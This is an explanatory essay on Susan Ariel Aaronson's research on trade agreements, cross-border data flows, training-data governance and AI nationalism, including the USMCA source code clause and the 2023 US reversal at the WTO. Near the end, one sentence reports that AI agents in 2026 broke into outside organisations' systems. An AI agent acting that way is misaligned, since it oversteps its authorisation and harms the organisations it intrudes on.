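# Susan Ariel Aaronson on data governance, trade and AI governance

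## Aaronson's career and the trade questions she started from

Susan Ariel Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University who writes about trade, data and artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that governments cannot govern AI well unless they govern the data behind it, and that they need shared international rules to do so.

### From trade history to AI

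Aaronson trained as a historian, and her CV of July 2025 lists a 1993 doctorate in economic and business history from Johns Hopkins University. Some of her earliest papers dealt with the American officials who planned the postwar trade system. Her books then took up the public politics of trade. *Trade and the American Dream* (1996) is a social history of US trade policy after the Second World War, and *Taking Trade to the Streets* (2001) describes earlier public efforts to shape globalization. *Trade Imbalance* (2007), written with Jamie Zimmerman, is about the struggle to weigh human rights in trade policymaking. Aaronson also worked on corporate social responsibility for much of the 2000s. She also held a research fellowship at Switzerland's World Trade Institute between 2008 and 2012 (Berkman Klein Center, 2016).

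The internet became one of Aaronson's main subjects around 2012, with the study *Can Trade Policy Set Information Free?* By 2018 her titles used "data" instead of "information", and since about 2022 most have concerned AI.

She directs the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University. The Hub dates from 2019, according to *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, a biography from the Balsillie School, a Canadian school of international affairs. It runs webinars and study groups for policymakers and the press, publishes papers, and maps how governments regulate data. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, which has published most of her recent long papers. One of them, *Data Disquiet* (2024), lists CIGI's supporters as including the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie.

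Her third post is at the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), where she is a co-principal investigator (one of the researchers who jointly lead the grant) and directs work on data and AI governance. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) announced the institute in May 2023. Two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fund it with a $20 million award. Ventsias (2026) reported that in August 2026 the institute gave just over $515,000 to five new research teams from Maryland, George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell. Aaronson's CV lists her grant as running to 2028.

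The other funding listed on the CV comes from varied sources. The Koch Foundation and a business education centre at George Washington gave $700,000 over three years for the Hub. The Ford and Minderoo foundations and Mastercard helped pay for its mapping work. The Hewlett Foundation paid for research on digital protectionism, a disputed label for digital rules that favour domestic firms, and the US Army Research Office gave $420,000 for a study of repression and civil conflict. Some funders have a stake in internet policy. The film studios' trade association, for instance, supported a series of internet seminars, though Aaronson later criticised the online copyright rules in a US-led trade deal for reducing access to information.

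She has kept publishing since that CV. In March 2026, the Elliott School announced two of her works with Michael Moreno, a research associate at the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (*Chatbots and AI-Enabled Manufacturing*, 2026). In one, they argue that AI-enabled manufacturing could bring a new era of overcapacity, with factories able to make more than the world will buy. In the other, they ask whether the leading chatbot developers act responsibly toward their users. The Hub also lists an article in which she proposes a Congressional Trade Office. She argues that Congress shares responsibility for trade policy but lacks the expertise to monitor what the president does with it.

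### Data governance and the pull of trade law

Data governance means the rules, institutions and technical arrangements that determine how firms and governments collect, use, share, protect and delete data. Aaronson (2021) wrote in *Data is disruptive* that most governments have national rules for personal data (such as a birthdate), proprietary data (such as a company's payroll) and public data (such as a census). No explicit international agreement governs the movement of data between countries. Trade agreements, though an odd tool for this purpose, have partly filled the gap.

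A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments make binding promises about how they will treat one another's goods, services and firms. A government that thinks another has broken a promise can bring a dispute before a panel, and a government that loses but keeps the offending rule risks retaliation, usually higher tariffs. Many of the promises require non-discrimination, which means a government may regulate as it likes as long as it does not treat foreign firms worse than its own, or one partner's firms worse than another's. Exceptions let a government break a promise for a stated aim such as privacy, public morals or national security, usually on the condition that the measure is necessary to that aim and is not disguised protection for local business.

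Suppose a country promises to let data move freely, then requires hospitals to keep patient records on servers inside its borders. It can defend the law as a privacy measure, but that defence is much stronger if the law applies to every hospital than if domestic firms may send the same records abroad.

A similar issue has already come before the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose founding agreements do not mention the internet. When presenting *The Digital Trade Imbalance and Its Implications for Internet Governance*, Aaronson (2016) pointed to two disputes in which WTO judges had nevertheless applied those agreements to it. In one, Antigua challenged US laws against online betting with foreign firms. The United States argued that the laws protected public morals. The judges accepted that aim but ruled against the United States because it could not show that the ban also applied to domestic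 companies taking bets on horse races.

Data entered trade agreements largely because the United States pushed for it. In 1997 President Clinton announced a framework for global electronic commerce. Tech Policy Press' *Americans Benefit from WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data* quotes the framework's commitment to "the broadest possible free flow of information across international borders". The administration planned to raise the issue with its main trading partners. From 2003 on, trade diplomats negotiated bilateral and regional deals, many of which made free flow the default, so a government that wanted to restrict data had to find an exception that covered the restriction.

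The case for using trade law, rather than a treaty on privacy or the internet, rested partly on the fact that trade law already existed and could be enforced. It also depended on how trade was defined. In *Information please* (2017), which the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub carries, Aaronson reasoned that many cross-border data flows are "essentially" traded because they have a direct or indirect link to a commercial transaction. In *Solutions digital trade imbalance*, an article for VoxEU, she went further and argued that a person who uses a messaging app with servers abroad has taken part in trade even if no money changes hands. She supported the point with an estimate by the economist Michael Mandel that cross-border information flows grew 49 percent between 2008 and 2012, while trade in goods and services grew 2.4 percent. That comparison is loose, since traffic can grow without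 a matching growth in value. The definition also creates a problem. If every message that crosses a border is trade, then rules on privacy, speech and policing all become possible trade barriers, and trade officials gain a say over matters they weren't appointed to settle. Aaronson saw this problem, and it is the subject of both her early papers on the question.

### Why trade agreements were not setting information free

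Aaronson (2015) began *Why Trade Agreements are not Setting Information Free* with a history that negotiators had largely forgotten. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States tried to write the free flow of information into trade agreements. Other governments resisted because they feared for their sovereignty, particularly their power to restrict data for privacy or national security reasons. When the United States and the European Union (EU) tried again in the new century, many states raised much the same objections and also complained that the US dominated both the internet economy and internet governance.

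She had set out the reasoning at more length in a post for the Institute for International Economic Policy (2014) at her university. Information, she argued there, is more than a thing people sell. The United Nations General Assembly called freedom of information a fundamental human right in 1946, and human rights law obliges states to give effect to it while letting them limit it for reasons such as national security, public order and the reputations of others. Aaronson also called information a global public good, meaning that its benefits are open to everyone, which is why she wanted governments to provide and regulate it together. (An economist might object that firms and states can and do hoard information, as she says herself, so that it is open to everyone only when somebody decides to open it.)

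The US and the EU both restricted information when it suited them. The US did so to protect intellectual property and national security, but called it protectionism when others did the same. The EU did so to protect privacy and to block hate speech and Holocaust denial. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency had been intercepting data on a huge scale. Several governments, including some in the EU, responded with their own restrictions, and some saw a chance to win business from American internet firms. Aaronson concluded that the effort to free information through trade deals might unintentionally be making the internet less free.

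This last step is the weakest in the argument. The order of events fits it, but mass surveillance would have given governments a reason to keep data at home even if trade negotiators had never raised the subject, and a history of the period cannot easily separate the two causes. Her account of policies made in isolation from one another is better supported. Neither the US nor the EU had tied its promotion of the free flow of data to its policies on digital rights, and the two disagreed on which restrictions were necessary and which were protectionist.

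### The digital trade imbalance

By the time of the 2016 paper, the United States had secured the rule it wanted on cross-border data transfers. In October 2015 it and eleven other countries concluded the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which said that "each party shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means". Earlier agreements by the US, Canada and the EU had only encouraged such transfers. The new clause was binding, with an exception for public policy measures that were neither discriminatory nor a disguised restriction on trade. Aaronson estimated that the deal would cover almost a quarter of the world's internet users, and thought that countries outside it would have to follow its rules when they exchanged data with members.

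The "imbalance" in her title is the gap between American enthusiasm for such rules and the reluctance of most US partners. She thought the partners had reasons to be reluctant. Eleven of the fifteen largest internet businesses were American and the other four Chinese, so a rule requiring free data flows looked to many governments like one that would benefit American companies. US officials also defined trade barriers very broadly. In the slides for the paper, Aaronson listed both "excessive" and "insufficient" privacy regulation among the barriers Washington objected to, and noted that the US had its own barriers, including procurement rules and server requirements for cloud services.

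She saw advantages in trade agreements. They are enforceable, their language is flexible enough to cover new technology, and common rules would spare firms the expense of complying with different ones in each country. A TPP member could even have used the clause to challenge another member's censorship if that censorship discriminated against foreign firms.

Her objections concerned who makes the rules and what trade rules are for. Governments negotiate trade deals slowly and in secret, whereas engineers, companies, civil society groups and officials had built the internet's rules together and mostly in the open. Trade agreements bind states, but firms are responsible for much of what happens to people's data. Trade law has traditionally dealt with market access, and privacy and data security are not market access questions. Most agreements also did not connect a government's trade obligations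 with its human rights obligations, though the free flow of information affects both. Her slides compared the positions of the EU, the US and Canada. None of the three had binding language on privacy, though the US was proposing binding language on data flows. The TPP did require its members to adopt some privacy rules. She asked why it covered spam but not malware.

Aaronson recommended that any government negotiating a binding free-flow clause add provisions on free expression, due process and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). She also wanted a WTO member to ask the organisation's secretariat which domestic restrictions count as trade barriers, and then to test the rules in a dispute. The two proposals are in tension, because if trade bodies are closed to the public and poorly equipped to judge rights, it is risky to let them decide which acts of censorship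 or privacy protection are legitimate. To the extent that she addressed this problem, she argued that governments were already regulating the internet through trade deals and should include the right clauses in them.

The United States, which had been the most enthusiastic supporter of free-flow rules, left the TPP in January 2017, before it took effect, and the other members kept the data clause in the agreement that replaced it. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for free-flow proposals at the WTO, a reversal that Aaronson, in *A difficult balance*, traces to national security worries. The older complaint persists. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that digital trade rules on the American model still restrict governments' power to regulate data flows or require local storage, just as more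 governments are trying to do so for the sake of privacy, taxation and competition in AI.

### What returns in the work on AI

Several of these concerns reappear, little changed, in her writing on AI. She still complains about silos. In a summary on TRAILS's page *Susan Ariel Aaronson*, she faults policymakers for failing to look at language models and their supply of data as a single system, much as she had faulted trade officials for ignoring the internet as a whole. Her unease about secret negotiations led to research on whether governments consult their citizens about AI. Drawing on the idea of information as a public good, she proposed an international agency to encourage data sharing. Her criticism of what she calls AI nationalism repeats her earlier suspicion that countries use high-minded rules to favour their own firms. She also remains concerned about the lack of international rules,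 and Aaronson (2024) wrote that negotiators had made little progress on governing the data that AI depends on.

In 2015 Aaronson worried mainly about governments that stopped information from moving, but with generative AI she worries at least as much about companies that copy text and images from websites whose authors never agreed to it.

She supports these arguments with three kinds of evidence. She reasons from the nature of data, which many people can use at once without using it up, to the rules it needs. She reads trade agreements, disputes and policy statements to establish what governments have promised and what they are still allowed to do. She also uses public documents, such as national AI strategies, to count and compare what governments actually do.

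## Her argument that AI rules should start with data

Governments usually regulate AI as a finished product, assessing how risky it is and deciding what it may do. Aaronson thinks they should start with the data used to train it. A language model learns to predict which words come next by training on enormous amounts of text, so its quality depends heavily on the text its developer chose. Copyright and privacy laws cover some of that text, but she argues that governments have not dealt with the collection as a whole.

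Aaronson built the argument over about six years. In *Data Is Different* (2018), she explained why data fits badly into rules written for goods and services. *Data Disquiet* (2024) applied that reasoning to chatbots. An earlier version circulated in 2023 as a working paper called *Data Dysphoria*.

### Why data is hard to govern

Economists call data non-rival because people can use it without using it up. A thousand laboratories can study the same hospital records at once. Aaronson (2023) concedes in *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?* that data is not quite a public good, since prices and intellectual property law can keep people out. But her description of data as both a commercial asset and a public good is still partly right, because the same records can earn money for a firm and help researchers track a disease.

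Data also does not fit the idea of trade well. A year after calling many data flows "essentially" traded, Aaronson pointed out that three of the US Commerce Department's four kinds of data flow involve no sale at a market price: non-commercial traffic such as military communications, files that businesses exchange without charge, and free services such as email and search. It is often hard to tell which country's law applies to an exchange, and people do not control the personal data that these services use.

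She reviewed the usual comparisons for data (oil, capital, labour, property and infrastructure) and thought two were useful to trade officials. Developing countries that treat data as infrastructure might plan how firms use it. The comparison with labour suggested an international body modelled on the International Labour Organization, which helped governments find common ground on working conditions when they feared a race to the bottom.

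The market for data is also opaque. Firms often do not have to tell people what they have collected, whether it is accurate or whether they have sold it. Language models have made this worse, as Aaronson documents in *Data Disquiet*. In 2018 OpenAI named the collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books used to train its first GPT model. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the data set, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed what percentage of the data for its first LLaMA model came from each source, including 67 percent from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. For LLaMA 2 it disclosed little more than that it had used "a new mix" of publicly available data.

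AI developers combine proprietary data, which they created, bought or otherwise acquired, with data from web scraping, in which automated programs copy websites from many countries. Officials regulate each type of data separately, so a regulator can do its job well without seeing the combined data.

### One web page and four gaps

Suppose a woman in France describes her cancer treatment on a free discussion site run by an American company. She signs her real name and pastes in several paragraphs from a newspaper. A crawler copies the page, and a developer in California uses it to train a chatbot. Aaronson identifies four gaps in the rules, and all four affect this page.

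The first issue is copyright. The page contains the woman's own writing and the newspaper's, and whether the developer needed permission to copy it depends on the country. Japan's 2018 law allows such copying unless it unreasonably harms the copyright holder. Singapore has a similar exception, which covers commercial use. The EU also has an exception for text and data mining, but rights holders can object. The British government proposed an exemption, then reconsidered after a parliamentary committee warned that it would reduce culture to "inputs" for AI. US statutes do not mention scraping, so American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. A European developer could claim a legal right over the data set as a database, but that would not settle whether it was entitled to copy the woman's page.

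Aaronson blames much of this confusion on developers who keep no record of data provenance, meaning where a data set came from and how they have changed it. A later American ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), supports her because its outcome depended partly on where copies of books had come from. A federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

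The page also holds a name and a medical history. European data protection law covers both, and most such laws require consent or another legal basis. The woman may have been happy for other patients to read her post, but she never agreed to its use in training. A developer who downloads data that someone else scraped has no direct way to reach her, and she would find it very hard to prove that a model had learned from her page. Regulators have acted against the companies instead. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the block after OpenAI announced new privacy controls. If the woman lived in the United States, she would have no general federal privacy law to invoke.

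The third gap concerns open-access sites, whose users write without pay. These sites can forbid scraping in their terms of service, but scrapers often ignore the terms. They can also post a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. A 2023 survey of the top 1,000 websites found that 306 blocked OpenAI's crawler but only 28 blocked Anthropic's. Sites can also sell access, as Reddit decided to do in June 2023, which angered the volunteers who moderate its forums. Aaronson found no country that had addressed whether developers should pay such sites, or whether the people who write and moderate them should get a share. She worries that contributors will stop posting, which would leave less information for everyone.

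Finally, no universal rule requires anyone to check whether the treatment the woman describes works, or whether patients who post online resemble those who do not. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 34 percent of the world's people had never used the internet as of 2022, so scraped data contains little by or about them. Scraped data also omits sites that refuse to take part. The Mozilla researcher Stefan Baack warned that Common Crawl is not representative of the web because sites such as Facebook and *The New York Times* block it.

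Closing one of these gaps can widen another. If the developer deletes the page to respect privacy and copyright, the data set becomes less complete and, without a French patient's account, less representative. Aaronson wants data sets that are accurate, complete and representative, and she also wants developers to respect consent and ownership. This conflict is a good reason for one authority to look at the whole mixture, but she offers no rule for deciding which aim should give way.

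### What she would have governments do

Aaronson set out her programme most clearly in a June 2023 opinion piece for the financial magazine *Barron's*, which TRAILS republished as *How to Regulate AI?*. She drew on a *Washington Post* investigation of C4, a data set that Google had filtered from 15 million websites. The newspaper found large amounts of personal data in it, along with material from sites that sell pirated goods and about 200 million instances of the copyright symbol.

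She asked Congress to do three things. The first was to pass a national privacy law and assign a specific agency to enforce it. The second was to have the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, write disclosure rules on the data behind AI. She reasoned that bad data can cost a company dearly, so how a firm obtains and uses data is "material" information for its shareholders. The third was to re-examine the legality of web scraping, and at least consider licensing AI firms that scrape and making them check what they collect.

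Aaronson developed the disclosure idea in *Data Disquiet*, proposing that firms report every quarter on the data they acquire and how they use it, and that outside auditors check the reports. She acknowledges that such corporate governance rules would not cover privately held or government-owned developers. The rules would also mainly protect investors. A company could tell its shareholders that it had scraped millions of medical stories without doing anything to help the woman in France.

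Licensing could strengthen the largest AI developers. Aaronson worries that only about 20 firms have the computing power, money and data to build large language models, and a licence that requires careful checks would cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one.

Aaronson's reliance on outside auditors has drawn less support. Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), agrees with her that regulators have concentrated on models and neglected data sets. But Cohen considers it "foolhardy" to count on companies or third-party auditors for adequate disclosure, given the history of financial regulation, and wants the state to require and enforce it. She also doubts that copyright licensing would improve the data, because much of the worst material online is also copyrighted. Privacy law would address only part of the problem, since models are also trained on much besides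 personal data.

### Sharing data, and who gets to keep it

If data can serve many people at once, firms and governments waste some of its value when they don't share it. Aaronson therefore proposes an international body called the Wicked Problems Agency. Wicked problems, such as climate change, cross borders and generations, and nobody knows how to solve them without creating others. She opens the proposal with a plea from the United Nations' trade and development body, made during the COVID-19 pandemic, for the world to treat some data as a global public good. It argued that vaccine research would have been much harder without international cooperation on data. It also reported that the largest digital firms had grown larger and more profitable during the pandemic.

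The agency would operate in the cloud and employ social scientists, climate and public health researchers, and data scientists. Firms and other organisations would send it lists of data that might reveal patterns in human behaviour or the climate. Staff would judge which sets were useful, and the agency would rent and analyse those. Owners would keep control of their data, earn some money and get good publicity. Aaronson hoped the agency, which would not govern data, would create an additional market and so slowly weaken the habit of treating data as national property.

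She preferred rent to mandatory sharing partly because of a theoretical model by Jan Kraemer and Shiva Shekhar. They found that mandatory sharing increases competition in secondary markets but gives the original firm less reason to innovate. Her proposal leaves open who would pay the rent and how the agency would set a price in a market she describes as opaque. She quotes a leaked Facebook document in which staff admitted they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, and a company in that position would struggle to list the data it has. The rent would also go to whoever holds the data rather than to the people it describes, though they might benefit from the research.

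In her view, governments also hoard data, many of them in the name of data sovereignty. The 2023 paper uses the term for policies that make organisations store and process data in its country of origin, under that country's rules. Aaronson had criticised such policies in *Data is disruptive*, citing India, which was debating strict limits on firms' use of personal data while exempting the government, and China, which exempted its public bodies from much of its own law. She also cited the United States, where the Trump administration issued orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat without, she noted, direct evidence that they shared data with China. President Biden withdrew those orders in June 2021. She also doubted that controlling data would bring the economic advantage governments hoped for, because researchers could not yet say whether larger stores of data give a country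 a competitive edge.

Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defends data sovereignty in *Data Sovereignty Doesn't Mean Data Isolationism* (2026). He agrees that local storage is "no panacea", because foreign laws may still apply to the data and foreign-controlled platforms may still process it. He instead defines sovereignty as the capacity to know who processes data and why, to use it with one's own technology, and to regulate it effectively. Without that capacity, he argues, poorer countries supply raw data to a few global firms that sell the results worldwide, and the value ends up elsewhere. He proposes investing in local technology and using taxes to discourage firms from collecting as much data as they can.

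Aaronson and Belli disagree partly over a word, since she attacks a policy that Belli also thinks inadequate. Their more substantive disagreement is about who gains when data moves. Aaronson's own figure of 20 firms, all in North America, Europe and Asia, supports Belli's position, because a country that opens its data may mostly be supplying companies that already have the means to exploit it. But closing its borders to data does not give a country engineers or computers. Neither author measures what a country gains or loses either way.

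### How well the argument holds up

In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, Aaronson (2024) wrote that most efforts to govern AI, including the EU AI Act, contain relatively little about data. This is a fair description of President Biden's executive order on AI, which by her count mentioned data 76 times but did little more than call for the protection of personal data and intellectual property. It is less fair to the EU AI Act, because Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document where training data came from and examine it for bias and gaps. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements are very close to her own criteria, and she notes in the same essay that the Act will require more information about data provenance for high-risk systems.

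Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2027 and 2028. So the EU has more law on data than Aaronson suggested, though the stricter standard does not apply to an ordinary chatbot. The woman in France might find the discussion site named in a developer's summary, but not her own page.

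Her claim that governments respond piecemeal fits China less well. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require lawful data sources, respect for intellectual property, consent for the use of personal data, and steps to make training data more accurate and diverse. This one regulation addresses three of her four gaps, at least on paper. Aaronson herself says that China has done more than any other country to connect data governance and AI governance, but she also cites analysts who find its rules vague or impractical.

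She selected countries for *Data Disquiet* because they had taken specific steps on scraping, language models or generative AI, and she says they are not a representative sample. Her examples can show that governments have answered the same question differently, as Japan and Britain did on copyright, but not how common the piecemeal approach is worldwide. They also cannot show that a more unified approach produces better data, because she does not compare the resulting data sets.

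Her account of why chatbots invent facts also needs correcting. She attributes these errors, known as hallucinations, to flawed data sets or the model's incorrect assumptions, and expects that more insight into the data would help to limit them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues argued that a model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues would expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers then add to the problem by using tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Fuller data could help with the rare facts, but records of where the data came from would not change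 how the tests are scored.

Cohen raises a deeper problem with asking for representative data. She argues that social media companies built their platforms to produce whatever holds people's attention, and that models trained on the resulting content learn those patterns along with the words. Even a perfectly representative sample of the web would therefore contain those patterns. She would keep certain material out of training, including data about what draws engagement, paid promotion and coordinated fake activity, much as environmental regulators remove a dangerous chemical at the point of manufacture. Her argument makes data more important to AI governance than Aaronson claims, but it casts doubt on representativeness, one of Aaronson's three tests of a good data set.

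Rules about training data are less useful when the harm comes from what an AI system does. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into outside organisations' systems. Privacy law might apply afterwards if an agent had opened somebody's records. Preventing the break-in depends mostly on what the agent can connect to, what its developer has authorised and who is watching it, and a full account of its training text would not determine any of these.

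## Her reading of trade agreements, from data flows to AI nationalism

In *What Are We Talking about When We Talk about Digital Protectionism?*, a 2018 article for the *World Trade Review*, Aaronson found that governments do not agree on what digital protectionism is. Trade rules cannot restrain it without that agreement.

Governments still disagree about which data and AI rules are trade barriers. Aaronson (2024) compared their official lists of barriers in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade deals, objected to data rules in several countries and in 2023 named AI regulation as a possible barrier. Canada and the EU, which also export AI, reported no barriers to AI. The American definition of data localization has also changed. In 2017 officials described it as "unnecessary requirements" to store data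 in a particular place, along with bans on sending it abroad. They later defined it as measures designed to favour domestic industries at the expense of foreign ones, and Aaronson took the change as a signal that some localization may be necessary. Because the definitions are so loose, a government's list of foreign barriers is weak evidence that the barriers are protectionist. The same caution applies to Aaronson's own later list of AI policies.

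Also in 2018, she and Patrick Leblond, who studies economic policy at the University of Ottawa, published *Another Digital Divide*. They argued that the United States, the EU and China were forming separate "data realms". The US used trade agreements to keep data moving, the EU let personal data leave for places that protected it, and China kept data under state control. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so a split among the three largest digital powers makes common rules hard to reach. In *A Plurilateral "Single Data Area" Is the Solution to Canada's Data Trilemma* (2020), Aaronson and Leblond argued that a smaller country cannot have free cross-border data flows, a high level of public trust and a purely national data protection regime all at once. They proposed that a group of countries form a single data area, which in effect means giving up the purely national regime.

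In *Data Minefield?*, her third work on the subject that year, Aaronson explained why AI made the issue more pressing. A translation app that directs a tourist to the best chips in Paris draws on searches and databases from many countries, so one government's data rules affect AI developers elsewhere. She thought the US was using trade agreements to get data from outside its own population of 318 million, while China attracted foreign AI research with a huge population, weakly enforced privacy rules and subsidies. Canada, with 38 million people, needed other countries' data, so it had to plan its trade and AI policies together. She also suggested that populous developing countries could make companies pay for their citizens' data. She guessed that few people knew trade agreements governed any of this.

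### Who may look at the source code

Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer to carry out. Since 2018, several trade agreements have included a source code clause, in which governments promise not to require a foreign firm to hand over its code in order to sell or use its software in their territory. The clause in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, is one of the broadest. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, contrasts it with the clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which covered only mass-market software and left out critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the USMCA has neither limit. It also protects any algorithm "expressed in that source code", and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

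An exception in the article allows a regulator or court to require a firm to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Aaronson analysed the clause in *Data Minefield?* while it was still an American proposal. She thought the United States wanted to shield its firms from disclosure even if Canada or Mexico required it to prevent discrimination or disinformation. In her view, the United States was using trade rules to "protect" its comparative advantage in AI. The general exceptions would cover a disclosure demand only if a government made it in the least trade-distorting way, and she wanted more clarity about when governments could act.

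Suppose an employer in Toronto uses a model from a California company to rank job applicants. A woman complains that it marks her down for the years she spent caring for her children. A Canadian regulator opens a case and demands the model's code. The exception covers this demand because the regulator is conducting a specific investigation and can keep the code confidential.

To catch such problems earlier, Canada could pass a law forbidding employers to use any hiring model until an auditor has examined its code. The law would make disclosure a condition of using the software, which Article 19.16 prohibits. Irion reads the exception as covering only case-by-case demands, so a general audit law would fall outside it. Canada could argue that auditing one named product is a specific "inspection" or "examination". Brookings' *Trade in a digital interoperability era* raises the same question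 about AI regulation under the USMCA and leaves it open.

If a dispute panel rejected that answer, Canada could still invoke the general exceptions, but it would have to show that it needed the code. The California company would reply that Canada could instead send the model thousands of invented applications, identical except for the gap in employment, and compare the scores. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, argue that tests from the outside are less thorough than tests with access to a system's inner workings. Irion says that the clause may even shield the interfaces used to query a system, since those are code too. That reading seems too broad for a simple test of this kind, because a regulator can use an interface without reading the code behind it, but the treaty does not settle the point.

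The choice of auditor also matters. Article 19.16 mentions regulators and courts, so a private auditing firm would have to argue that it was acting for one of them. A trade union that wanted to check the model before the employer installed it could not make that argument. Jones and colleagues found similar gaps in newer British agreements, which add "designated conformity assessment bodies" without defining them. They suggest extending the exception to any assessment by or on behalf of a regulator. A government department that bought the model for its own hiring would have more freedom, because the USMCA's digital chapter exempts public procurement.

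A regulator that followed Aaronson's advice to start with the data might avoid part of the problem, because Article 19.16 does not mention training data. The model was probably trained on records of past hiring, so Canada could ask where those records came from and whether the successful candidates included people with career breaks. This approach still carries some risk, because Jones and colleagues warn that "source code" has no settled meaning and that a panel could read it to include data sets.

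The case for the clause begins with forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign firm give up valuable knowledge in return for market access. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* points out that firms closely guard most commercial source code, that some countries require access to it, and that US officials had identified such demands as part of the problem in China. A firm cannot recover a lost secret by winning a case later. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours free data flows, lists the protection of source code and algorithms among the chapter's most important commitments.

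Jones and colleagues accept that developers need confidentiality but doubt that the source code clause provides it. The governments accused of forcing disclosure have not signed treaties that contain the clause. Companies normally cannot enforce it themselves, but they can sue under domestic trade secrets law. Jones and colleagues would therefore drop source code clauses and strengthen the trade secrets rules in trade agreements. Irion explains that the clause survives because its supporters see it as a "gold standard" and want as many countries as possible to adopt it before they negotiate with harder partners. That is a reasonable bargaining strategy, but Canada gives up some freedom to regulate now in return for pressure on China that may never produce a result.

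In 2018 Aaronson suspected the US of using the clause to protect its lead. In *The Age of AI Nationalism*, she listed Chinese and Russian demands for source code among policies that discriminate against foreign firms, though she left source code out of the analysis that followed. Both complaints can be right, but there is no rule for distinguishing a Canadian auditor from an official who wants to pass the code to a local competitor.

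### The American reversal at the WTO

About 90 governments have been negotiating digital trade rules at the WTO. In October 2023 the USTR announced that the United States would no longer support several proposals it had long promoted. According to ITIF's *China Gains as US Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations* (2023), these proposals would have protected cross-border data flows and source code, and banned forced localization and discrimination against foreign digital products. US officials said they needed "policy space" to regulate large technology companies.

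In a *Fortune* piece that December, reprinted by TRAILS, Aaronson called the decision a mistake and accused the United States of attacking a digital trade order it had led. She thought it would damage American credibility, since the administration was endorsing free data flows elsewhere. In November it had promised to support them in a joint statement with Japan, and in December the White House held meetings to reconsider the decision. The inconsistency continued into 2024. According to CEPA's *US U-Turn Undermines Free, Open Internet*, the USTR cut the coverage of localization measures in its annual report on trade barriers that March by more than 70 percent compared with 2022, but in May Secretary of State Antony Blinken publicly supported cross-border data flows.

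She also argued that American AI companies needed more and better data, which they could get only if many countries agreed on rules for moving it. This argument is less convincing, because a free-flow rule lets a company move existing data but does not create records of people who have never been online, the people she most wants data sets to include.

In Tech Policy Press, Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel defended the reversal, writing that some of the proposals would set "binding and enforceable constraints on domestic tech policy", affecting privacy, civil rights, competition and the oversight of AI. Aaronson replied in the same outlet in February 2024 that the United States already had policy space, because every trade agreement contains exceptions, and that it could regulate at home while negotiating abroad. She compared the American argument to that of India, which had stayed out of the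 talks because it claimed sovereignty over its people's data.

Her reply depends on how far a government can trust the exceptions. They give it a defence after another country has complained, and the United States lost the internet gambling case although its aim was legitimate. A regulator that expects a long dispute over what is "necessary" may weaken a law before passing it. Jones and colleagues cite a report that the EU narrowed its AI Act's rules on access to source code to fit its trade commitments. Aaronson herself asked for clearer exceptions in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with her confidence in 2024. But staying out of the talks does not make the exceptions clearer, and Washington could have pressed for better ones.

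Security was a motive alongside regulating technology companies. The security worries that Aaronson traces in *A Difficult Balance* also led to executive orders restricting the sale and transfer of data to China and other adversaries. The two motives call for different policies, because restraining Google requires freedom to regulate domestic companies, whereas guarding against Chinese intelligence requires freedom to discriminate against a particular country.

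The negotiators settled on a text in July 2024 without binding rules on data flows, localization or source code. The United States did not sign it, and Ivarsson and Cedillo (2025) examine that decision in connection with the country's growing attention to national security. Under the USMCA, however, the United States is still bound to Canada and Mexico by the older American rules, which it declined to support at the WTO. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the trade compliance association ICPA, reported on 18 October that the agreement's digital chapter was under active negotiation but legally unchanged.

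The review has revived the argument over Article 19.16. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* warns that the clause could obstruct efforts to regulate AI or address the effects of social media algorithms on children. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* favours keeping the digital chapter, but notes that all three governments are moving towards more state control of data and digital infrastructure.

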